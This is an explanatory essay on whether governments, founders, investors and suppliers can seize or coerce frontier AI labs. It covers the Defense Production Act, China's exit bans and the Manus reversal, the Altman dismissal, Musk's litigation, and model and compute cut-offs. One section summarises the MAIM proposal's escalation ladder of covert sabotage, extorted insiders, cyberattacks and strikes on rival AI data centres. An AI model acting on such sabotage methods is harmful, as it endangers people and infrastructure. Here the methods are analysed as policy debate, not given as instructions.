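Congress passed the Defense Production Act early in the Korean War to steer heavy industry towards military needs. Later governments used it to build up aluminium and titanium production and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier lab, points out that governments usually did this by making the work profitable. Most of the act is temporary, and Congress has to keep renewing it.

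The act also allows compulsion, and its best-known power is the priority order. The president, or a department acting for him, can require a company to accept a contract that he considers necessary for national defence and to fill it ahead of other orders. A cloud company that received such an order would have to serve the Pentagon first, even if a lab had already booked the capacity. The act shields the company from damages claims by customers whose orders are delayed as a result. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to deter a lab, but its executives would probably take the prison term seriously.

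The allocation power lets the president direct where materials, services and facilities go. He could, for example, tell a chip maker to send its output to one lab instead of another. Before using this power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that he can't otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting that market.

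The government can also demand information. President Biden used this power in October 2023 to order companies to report on the training, safety testing and physical security of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

None of these powers transfers ownership. A lab that obeys a priority order still has its weights, managers and shareholders.

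### Changing a model or its terms

The government would have had a fairly good case under the act if Anthropic could have met Hegseth's demand by deleting two clauses from a contract. The act lets the president judge which contracts national defence requires, and a priority order would be of little use if the supplier could defeat its purpose by restricting how the buyer uses the product.

But the priority power concerns whose order a company fills first, and it doesn't expressly let the government rewrite the terms. The Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject a priority order from a buyer who won't meet its regularly established terms of sale or payment. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was such a term, since the two limits had always applied to the military. The government could answer that the phrase refers to matters such as price and delivery. It could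 also amend the regulation, because the exception isn't in the statute.

Retraining is harder to compel. Under the same regulations, a company may reject an order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform, and a version of Claude without refusals might well be such an item. The government's best reply is that the act defines services broadly enough to include effort needed to develop a critical technology, and it could add that labs retrain their models all the time. In March 2020 President Trump invoked the act to make General Motors build ventilators, but the company was already preparing to build them, so the episode did not test whether it could have refused.

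jhallard adds a practical objection. A government can write a specification for a ventilator, but it cannot specify exactly how a model should behave after training. If it orders a model that is just as intelligent and never refuses, and the result turns out slightly worse at some tasks, a court would struggle to say whether the lab had complied.

A lab could also make a constitutional argument that its model's answers and refusals express the lab's own choices, so an order to change them compels it to speak. The government would reply that it is buying a tool, and that a refusal to sort intercepted messages is no more speech than a lock on a machine. The lab's argument seems stronger for a model that writes political essays than for one that processes sensor data, and a general-purpose model does both. On balance, the act looks better suited to obtaining an existing model quickly than to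 making a lab build a different one.

### The limit set by the steel seizure case

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution, and that Truman had it from neither. Being commander in chief did not allow him to seize private property to keep factories running. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

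Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. He put the steel seizure in the weakest category. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting, thought a president had to be able to keep troops in the field supplied with steel until Congress could act.

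The Defense Production Act then contained a power to requisition property. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions for using it and called the procedure too cumbersome for the emergency. Congress let that power lapse in 1953, so a president who seized a lab today could not rely on it. A section of the 1948 military draft law still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. But it covers only "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, so applying it to a commercial model would be hard to justify.

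*Youngstown* therefore restrains a president acting alone. Congress could still authorise a seizure, provided the government paid the owners fair compensation, as the Fifth Amendment requires. jhallard assumes that a sufficiently determined government will always get the law changed. That is plausible in a major war, but in calmer times winning the votes for a bill takes months, which would give the lab's owners time to lobby and its staff time to leave.

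### What a state could take, and what could walk out

A government that won the legal fight could copy the weights and occupy the data centres. jhallard estimates that another lab with the skill could use captured computing capacity within weeks, whereas new chip orders take months or years. Training data and code are also easy to copy but harder to reuse, because an improvement designed for one lab's model may not work in another's.

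Much of the rest is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that its holders have never written down and perhaps couldn't. According to jhallard, labs have no dependable recipe for a leading model. Experiments succeed for reasons nobody understands, training runs give disappointing results that take a long time to investigate, and managers make expensive decisions on instinct. A few researchers in each speciality can make the difference between a leading lab and a mediocre one. Many of them are already worth tens of millions of dollars or more, and they can move to a rival because California does not enforce non-compete agreements.

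From this, jhallard builds a scenario in which the government wins each dispute but gains control of the lab only after other labs have moved ahead. It first obtains the existing model, which falls behind the best models within about three months. It then obtains the newest model, finds that refusals are built into the weights, and forces the lab to train a version without them. The work takes twice as long as usual because staff have stopped working late. Three or four key people leave within a month, beginning with senior researchers who work on the model's values. Teams need reorganising, investors become alarmed, and the government has to guarantee the lab's debts in return for seats on the board.

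jhallard's scenario is invented, and each misfortune in it leads too neatly to the next. The real evidence jhallard offers is Meta, which hired leading researchers from rivals on very large pay packages and, as of early 2026, had not caught up with the top American labs. This supports the claim that a company can't quickly buy a good team. It is weaker evidence about seizure, because a state that seizes a lab starts with a team and has to keep enough of it.

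How much the departures matter can be put roughly in figures. Let *L* be the lab's lead over a rival, measured in months of the rival's progress, and let *f* be the lab's speed after the seizure as a fraction of the rival's. The lead shrinks by 1 − *f* each month, so it lasts

*L* / (1 − *f*) months.

jhallard put the American labs' lead over Chinese ones at about seven months in early 2026. If a seized lab with that lead stopped improving altogether, its Chinese rivals would draw level in seven months. At half the rivals' speed it would stay ahead for 14 months, and at 80% for 35. A government that kept most of the staff working might think the bargain worthwhile. Against other American labs, which are often only weeks apart, even a small slowdown would cost the seized lab its place.

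A state may not need to stay at the frontier, though. Seized weights don't get worse with age, and a government that has the weights, enough compute and some competent engineers can run the model on its own terms for years. jhallard accepts that older models are good enough for some military purposes, where reliability matters more than top test scores. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was about using a model it already had. Cyberwarfare is different because an opponent with a slightly better model may find weaknesses that the older one misses.

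Pay and legal constraints would keep some of the staff from leaving. Newer employees have less money than the early ones, so they have more reason to stay for the salary. Many researchers are in the United States on visas tied to their work, which gives officials leverage over them. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law still bind people who resign, and if the government classified the research, disclosing it could be a crime. But these duties only stop people from sharing what they know and don't require them to keep working. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, and the Defense Production Act excludes employment contracts from priority orders. Even if Congress drafted researchers into the armed forces, it could not make them try hard.

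Labs may become easier to seize as they automate their own research. jhallard thinks a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, while one in which 15 executives oversee automated research would resemble a defence contractor, which governments know how to manage. On this view, a government could wait until the people who might resign matter less. Nobody knows whether AI will be able to do the work of the most valuable researchers.

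The claim that seizure would fail is fairly convincing if the government wants the next model soon, but weak if it would settle for the current one.

### How China keeps hold of staff and companies

China has dealt with the risk of departure more directly, by controlling who may leave the country. In March 2025 The Decoder reported, citing insiders, that employees working on models at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, had to hand in their passports and could no longer travel abroad freely. Officials in its parent company's home province were also screening investors before they could meet the management. The Decoder could not establish whether the company or the state had ordered the travel limits, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees they covered.

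In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that people doing advanced AI work at private Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, needed official approval to go abroad. Information Age noted that Bloomberg's sources did not say how widely the rule applied or to which jobs. By late September the authorities had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. These reports rest on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg. They are credible because China has long imposed similar limits on nuclear scientists, leading academics and executives of state companies, though applying them to private firms is new.

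An approval requirement is milder than an exit ban, which forbids a person to leave at all. China's rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September and cover people whom officials consider a danger to the country's "industrial or technological security", according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). They also cover people who break technology-export rules, and Pandey (2026), in *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans*, reports that analysts worry about how broad the rules are.

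The fullest example of an exit ban used in a dispute over an AI company is Manus. The company is not a frontier lab, but it makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. Its founders started it in Beijing, and Fortune (2026) reports that they moved its office to Singapore in July 2025. That December, Meta announced it was buying the company for about $2 billion.

In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two founders of the AI startup Manus, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Meta said its purchase of Manus had met all legal requirements, Quartz (2026) reports.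 On 27 April the agency prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement, according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

Undoing Meta's completed purchase of Manus took months. From the start of June, Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data and stopped its own employees from using Manus on internal projects, according to The Straits Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*. Earlier investors, including the Chinese internet company Tencent, raised money to buy the shares back. *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, in the state-run newspaper Global Times, dates the company's return to independence to 1 September and quotes officials who say China reviewed the deal according to law.

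People familiar with the matter told the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that the travel restrictions on both founders had ended and that Xiao had been travelling between China and Singapore (*Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*, 2026). In October Manus announced that it had raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, and advertised 17 jobs, all in Beijing. A person close to the deal told the newspaper that regulators had achieved their aim and that Chinese capital now dominated the company's ownership. In December Manus was still operating from Singapore, with just over a hundred staff there, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026).

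China thus reversed the sale without seizing the company. Whether it coerced the founders depends partly on Chinese law, which may well have permitted a travel ban while officials investigated. But RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*, citing the Financial Times, reports that regulators planned to lift the ban after the company agreed to undo the sale. If the founders' freedom to travel depended on undoing the sale, officials were using an investigative power to obtain a commercial result, which is close to the blackmail problem even if each step was lawful. Regulators also assured Manus that its business would not suffer once it had satisfied them, so fear was not its only reason to comply.

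The method works best on people the state can still reach. Bloomberg suggests China's travel curbs may push engineers with international ambitions to go abroad earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to restrict. China would then lose some of the people it most wants to keep.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A state that seized its own labs to win an AI race would also have to consider how other states might react. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is a paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It discusses a proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" that would use the Defense Production Act to gather chips and leading researchers at a site in the desert. The paper argues that China could see the site by satellite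 and would not wait for the project to succeed.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that states deter one another from building superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that a state that built superintelligence and kept control of it could dominate every other state, while a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to disable the project in either case, and a state that expects this has little reason to begin.

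"Superintelligence Strategy" lists the ways a state could respond to a rival's AI project, in order of escalation. They are spying, covert sabotage (which might involve insiders whom the state has extorted), open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres or power plants, and wider hostilities. The paper argues that sabotage is much easier than defence, and that the major powers are therefore already in a state of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Moving a data centre underground could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

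The compliance rule implies that the threat works only if a state expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance but leave its ordinary AI projects alone. Both expectations depend on rivals being able to tell the two apart, which is difficult. Satellite photos of a data centre can't show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to automate AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies is easy, and that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI inspectors could examine a project on site and protect its secrets by reporting only whether it keeps to agreed limits, though they call this idea speculative. Until it works, a state may sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

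A threat to attack a nuclear-armed rival's data centres is hard to make credible because the attack might start a war. The paper argues that physical strikes are probably unnecessary, since cyberattacks cost less and leave fewer signs, and that a state would act if it believed its survival was at stake. Its historical examples give this argument mixed support. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack took place. Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged Iran's enrichment equipment and delayed its nuclear programme, but did not end it. A lab with backup copies of its weights could probably recover from sabotage too.

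Secrecy also weakens the threat. Covert sabotage may stop a training run, but if the lab blames a software fault, its government learns nothing about what its rivals will tolerate. In Schelling's terms, the attacker has taken what it wants instead of making the other side give it up. The paper accepts that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge, yet it also values attacks that could pass for ordinary training failures, so states would need to announce the policy while hiding when they use it.

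A state might also misread a limited cyberattack as the start of a larger one and retaliate. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree in advance what each level of escalation means, build data centres far from cities and keep advanced chips away from reckless governments and terrorists. They list defining the thresholds among the problems that have no purely technical solution. That may be the hardest part of the plan, because AI improves gradually and each step may look too small to justify a war.

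The paper's plan is also hard to reconcile with ordinary security. States would protect weights from terrorists and thieves, but agree not to fortify large data centres so heavily that rivals could no longer sabotage them. In principle they could do both, since weights can be protected without fortifying the whole data centre. In practice, a lab that screens its staff and isolates its networks to keep thieves out also makes covert sabotage harder, so a rival that still wanted to stop it would have to consider more violent methods.

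## How have founders, investors, rivals and suppliers fought for control of labs?

Private parties have fought over labs too, using votes, job offers, lawsuits, takeover bids and supply contracts. The best-known contest was at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days the board agreed to take him back, because almost all the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft.

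### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board controlled that company. Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed about $13 billion by 2023 without getting a seat on the board. The directors owed their legal duty to the nonprofit's mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, so they could dismiss Altman without asking investors or staff.

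OpenAI's board had six directors. Three were founders: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman from his job and Brockman from the chairmanship. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned from the company the same day.

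Executives and investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday night the board instead hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. A few hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. On Monday OpenAI's staff circulated a letter saying they might follow the two men there unless the directors reinstated both and then resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

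Toner gave the board's side in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the directors, misrepresented events and sometimes lied to them. In her account, they learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Altman did not tell them he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

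Sutskever gave his account under oath in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial the following spring. He had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also conceded that the board was inexperienced and had rushed the process.

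The staff complained mainly about how the board had acted. They wrote in their letter that they had repeatedly asked for specific facts and received no written evidence, and that the directors were not competent to oversee the company. They also claimed that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That is shocking to an employee, but it is a defensible reading of the directors' legal duty, which was to the mission, not the business.

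These accounts mostly don't contradict each other, since the directors described how Altman treated them and the staff described how the directors treated everyone else. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's behaviour had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to worries about safety or finances. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence.

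### Why the votes were not enough

Nobody seriously disputed the board's right to dismiss Altman, but the directors were about to be left running a company with hardly any employees. Their know-how would have gone to Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran OpenAI's models in its own data centres. "We are below them, above them, around them," Nadella said that week. A team that moved to Microsoft could therefore have resumed work far sooner than one starting from nothing.

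One engineer's threat to resign has little effect on a board, but hundreds of employees signed this one publicly, so each could see that the others were likely to leave too. Microsoft's promise of a job for everyone also made quitting much less risky than usual. In the terms of the compliance rule, this made *p*, the chance of harm after a refusal, very high. The chance of harm after compliance, *q*, was close to zero because the staff wanted to stay at an OpenAI led by Altman. They also stood to lose money, since investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed along with the company.

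The directors had misjudged how the staff would react. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to cheer, but had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Publishing evidence on the Friday might have won some of them over, though many were loyal to Altman and had shares to sell. Sutskever also testified that over the weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have run OpenAI, and that it failed because of practical obstacles. He said he had opposed the merger and Toner had been the most supportive. Toner has disputed his description of her position.

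The staff's threat to quit was hard bargaining rather than coercion, because the directors had no right to their labour. Microsoft was also free to offer them jobs, unless its contracts with OpenAI forbade it. It would have been coercion if Microsoft had threatened to withhold computing capacity it owed OpenAI, or if managers had threatened the careers of colleagues who wouldn't sign the letter. Some employees later told reporters that they had felt pressure to sign, but social pressure alone isn't coercion.

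The outcome also shows how much bargaining can achieve without violating anyone's rights. The board was meant to restrain the chief executive on the public's behalf, but he returned with a board that his supporters had helped choose. He regained his seat on it in March 2024.

### Musk's first attempt, and his lawsuit

Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who gave it $38 million, tried to gain control of it in 2017. That year the founders concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money for the compute they needed, and they discussed creating a company. In emails that OpenAI later published, Musk sought a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever objected in an email that this could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of work. In the same email,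 they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay. In early 2018 he proposed taking control of OpenAI through a majority stake or by merging it into his car company, Tesla, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The others refused and he left the board. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that he cut off donations he had already promised. His pressure over money was hard bargaining if he was free to stop donating, but if any of those promises was legally binding, threatening to break it to gain control would have been attempted coercion.

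In 2023 Musk founded a rival lab, xAI, and in 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. He accused them of taking his money for a charity and then turning the charity into a business that enriched them, and he later added Microsoft as a defendant. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations came with no conditions and that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, as The Decoder (2026) reports. Brockman had written in his private journal about reaching $1 billion and had called the nonprofit mission "a lie", according to The Next Web (2026), and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited those entries when she let the case go ahead.

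### The $97.4 billion bid

In February 2025, while OpenAI was trying to remove its business from the nonprofit's control, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Altman turned them down on social media the same day, and the board unanimously rejected the offer that week.

The bid could put pressure on OpenAI even if the board never considered accepting it. A charity that gives up control of a valuable business has to receive a fair price, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were examining OpenAI's plans. Once a buyer had publicly offered $97.4 billion, OpenAI would have struggled to justify paying the nonprofit much less. A higher price would have left less for investors and staff.

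Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if the board halted the conversion and preserved the charity's mission. OpenAI saw this as evidence that he never meant to buy anything. It also pointed out that he was suing to keep the charity's assets out of private hands while offering to buy them himself. In April 2025 it filed counterclaims, calling the bid a sham and part of a campaign of harassment. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, identifies the main counterclaims as unfair competition under California law and interference with OpenAI's prospective business. Musk and xAI denied the allegations in a formal answer on 10 August 2026.

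A genuine offer to buy is hard bargaining, even when the buyer hopes to embarrass the seller. Musk could also defend his condition for withdrawing the bid, because it concerned the same dispute as his lawsuit. The judgement depends on whether the consortium had the money and intended to buy. If it never meant to complete a purchase, the bid was a deception meant to raise a rival's costs, and the offer to withdraw it was an attempt to win a concession in return for ending a harm that Musk had no right to inflict. No court has decided whether the bid was genuine.

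OpenAI partly changed course in May 2025, when it announced that the nonprofit would keep control. In October it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. StartupCafe's *OpenAI (ChatGPT) se restructurează ca și „corporație în beneficiu public”, pentru profit*, a Romanian report, counts Musk among the obstacles to the original plan. OpenAI attributed the change to its talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Both explanations may be right, and the public record doesn't show how much Musk's bid and lawsuit contributed.

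### The message to Brockman

Two days before the trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026, Musk asked Brockman whether OpenAI was interested in a settlement. OpenAI's lawyers described the exchange in a court filing on 3 May. They wrote that Brockman suggested both sides drop their claims and that Musk replied that before the week was out "you and Sam will be the most hated men in America," according to Reuters' *Musk sought settlement with OpenAI before Oakland trial, filing shows* (2026). Musk allegedly added, "If you insist, so it will be." The Next Web reports instead that Brockman asked Musk to drop his claims against the individual defendants. *Elon Musk sent ominous texts to Greg Brockman, Sam Altman* notes that the filing did not include copies of the messages, so the public has only OpenAI's account of them.

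OpenAI wanted the jury to see the exchange. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused because American courts generally keep settlement talks out of evidence, so that people can negotiate without fear that their words will be used against them.

If the quotation is accurate, it has the form of a threat, because "If you insist" makes public hatred depend on what Brockman does next. But Musk could have been predicting the effect of the evidence he was about to present, in which case the message was crude bargaining. A plaintiff may tell a defendant that a trial will be humiliating, and a defendant has no right to be spared truthful testimony. The message would be attempted coercion if Musk meant that he would spread falsehoods about the two men or get people to harass them. Such a threat would have been credible, since he owns the social network X and has an enormous following there. Either way, the message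 could intimidate, because a person who expects to become one of the most hated men in the country has reason to fear for his safety as well as his reputation.

### A verdict on the calendar

On 18 May a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jurors found that any harm to Musk had come before the cut-off dates for his three claims, which International Business Times gives as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. The jury was only advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers made the final decision. She adopted the verdict and said that substantial evidence supported it.

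According to Mondaq, the verdict form instructed jurors to stop once they found that a claim had been filed too late. They therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to run OpenAI as a charity, or whether Microsoft had helped them. Musk overstated the result when he wrote afterwards that the only question was "WHEN they did it", because the jury had not decided whether they did it. The jury also made no finding on the claim by OpenAI's lead lawyer, Bill Savitt, that the lawsuit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

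Musk promised to appeal. Other claims in the case are still open, so he first needed the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. He requested one on 19 May. She had not granted the request when Mondaq described the case some time after 10 August, and Musk had not yet filed a notice of appeal. Some reports of an appeal concern another case, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets by hiring xAI employees. Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin, who also heard Anthropic's California case, dismissed the trade secrets case for good. xAI then appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

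In claims that are still undecided, Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft discouraged investors from funding rivals and tied OpenAI's technology and computing to Microsoft, at the expense of competitors such as xAI. In June Judge Gonzalez Rogers expressed doubts about these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but she asked for fuller arguments instead of dismissing them. In July she appointed a mediator to seek a settlement of the whole dispute, including OpenAI's counterclaims.

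Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI could be both a legitimate claim and a weapon against a competitor. He gave the money at issue and the judge thought the evidence deserved a trial, so the suit was not a hopeless one brought only to burden an opponent. He also stood to gain commercially if OpenAI had to unwind its restructuring. A mixed motive doesn't make a fair claim coercive, but proof that Musk knew his claims were past the legal deadline and brought them anyway to drain OpenAI's money would show coercion. OpenAI also used the litigation for its own purposes, including to subpoena nonprofits that had criticised it.

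### Cutting off a customer's models

A lab can also pressure a rival by refusing to sell to it. Many software companies build products on models rented from labs, and one lab may buy a company that depends on another lab's models.

In June 2025, after the press reported that OpenAI was about to buy the coding tool Windsurf for about $3 billion, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic gave less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to reserve it for lasting customers. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Google hired Mohan, the software company Cognition bought the rest of Windsurf, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access.

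Anthropic's cut-off of Windsurf was a refusal to supply a future competitor. It doesn't fit the definition of coercion, because Anthropic made no public demand. If Windsurf's contract guaranteed longer notice, Anthropic broke the contract. If Anthropic had also promised to restore access once the founders rejected OpenAI's offer, that would have been coercion, because Anthropic would have used something it owed Windsurf to control a sale. Neither company published the contract, and no evidence of such a promise has emerged.

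OpenAI was the supplier in the next dispute. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026 and completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor, another coding tool, on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that the contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. It gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, but withheld its future models from Cursor in the meantime.

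OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to obey its terms of service. It claimed that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI. It also cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI had broken OpenAI's terms. Musk had acknowledged that xAI trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights, so a lab has reason to worry about who sees large volumes of its model's answers.

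Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", but that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Musk said he couldn't care less. Cursor's customers could switch to other models or connect their own OpenAI accounts, although Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) notes that those accounts would not work for autocomplete or background agents. Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. It had earlier refused to keep supplying a tool that OpenAI was about to own, but it had good reason to stay on friendly terms with SpaceX, whose data centres it was renting.

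On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access to its models without setting a new cutoff date. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build at the end of the month, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Grok Build now offers the entire GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model. OpenAI said the agreement contains stronger protections for its models and their outputs. The companies disclosed no financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

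OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI. Clubic stresses that nobody has confirmed these guesses.

OpenAI's August notice looks like hard bargaining, whether or not the company meant it as an opening move. SpaceX bought a company whose contract let OpenAI leave, and OpenAI used that right within the agreed time. OpenAI's stated reason was also connected to the remedy, since the new agreement covers how SpaceX may use the models. OpenAI sells a competing coding tool, so it may have had a commercial motive too, but American competition law rarely requires a company to supply its rivals. The blackmail problem would arise if OpenAI had privately offered to restore access in return for something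 unrelated, such as Musk's silence about Altman. The terms are secret, so outsiders can't rule that out, but nothing public suggests it.

### Who can take back the compute?

A compute supplier has much more power over a lab than a lab has over a coding tool that uses its models. The tool can change models fairly quickly, but a lab that loses a data centre may have to wait months for another.

OpenAI had a close arrangement of this kind with Microsoft for years. ChatGPT users have sued Microsoft, alleging that it undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge dismissed the proposed class's antitrust claim but refused to send the rest of the dispute to private arbitration. Microsoft also had a right of first refusal, which required OpenAI to offer it new computing business before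 any other supplier, but gave this up in October 2025 in the agreement that accompanied OpenAI's reorganisation. Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft Locks In OpenAI Partnership Through 2032* reports that in the same agreement OpenAI committed to buying a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and confirmed Microsoft's stake of about 27%.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that, during negotiations with Microsoft, OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing it of anticompetitive behaviour and asking regulators to review the companies' contract. Threatening to do so to win better terms would come close to the blackmail problem, although the complaint would at least have concerned the contract under negotiation. OpenAI is not known to have made the threat openly.

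SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose AI models compete with its own. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in two SpaceX data centres, Colossus and Colossus II. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), citing SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing, reports that either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month on similar terms, except that the 90-day exit is available only after 31 December 2026, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* by the newsletter writer capefearadvisors.

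Musk also claimed on X that SpaceX has the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI does things that "harm humanity". Fortune (2026) reported that the companies' press release did not mention this condition, and Euronews (2026) reported that nobody had confirmed whether the contract contains it. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

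The 90-day exit matters more than the disputed condition, because SpaceX can use it without giving any reason. A right to reclaim the capacity would add something only if it took effect sooner. The length of notice has a large effect on a supplier's leverage, which a simple formula can show. Let *r* be the months a lab needs to replace the capacity and *n* the months of notice. Let *v* be what the capacity earns the lab each month and *m* the monthly price, which the lab stops paying once the service ends. The harm from a withdrawal is then

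*H* = (*r* − *n*)(*v* − *m*).

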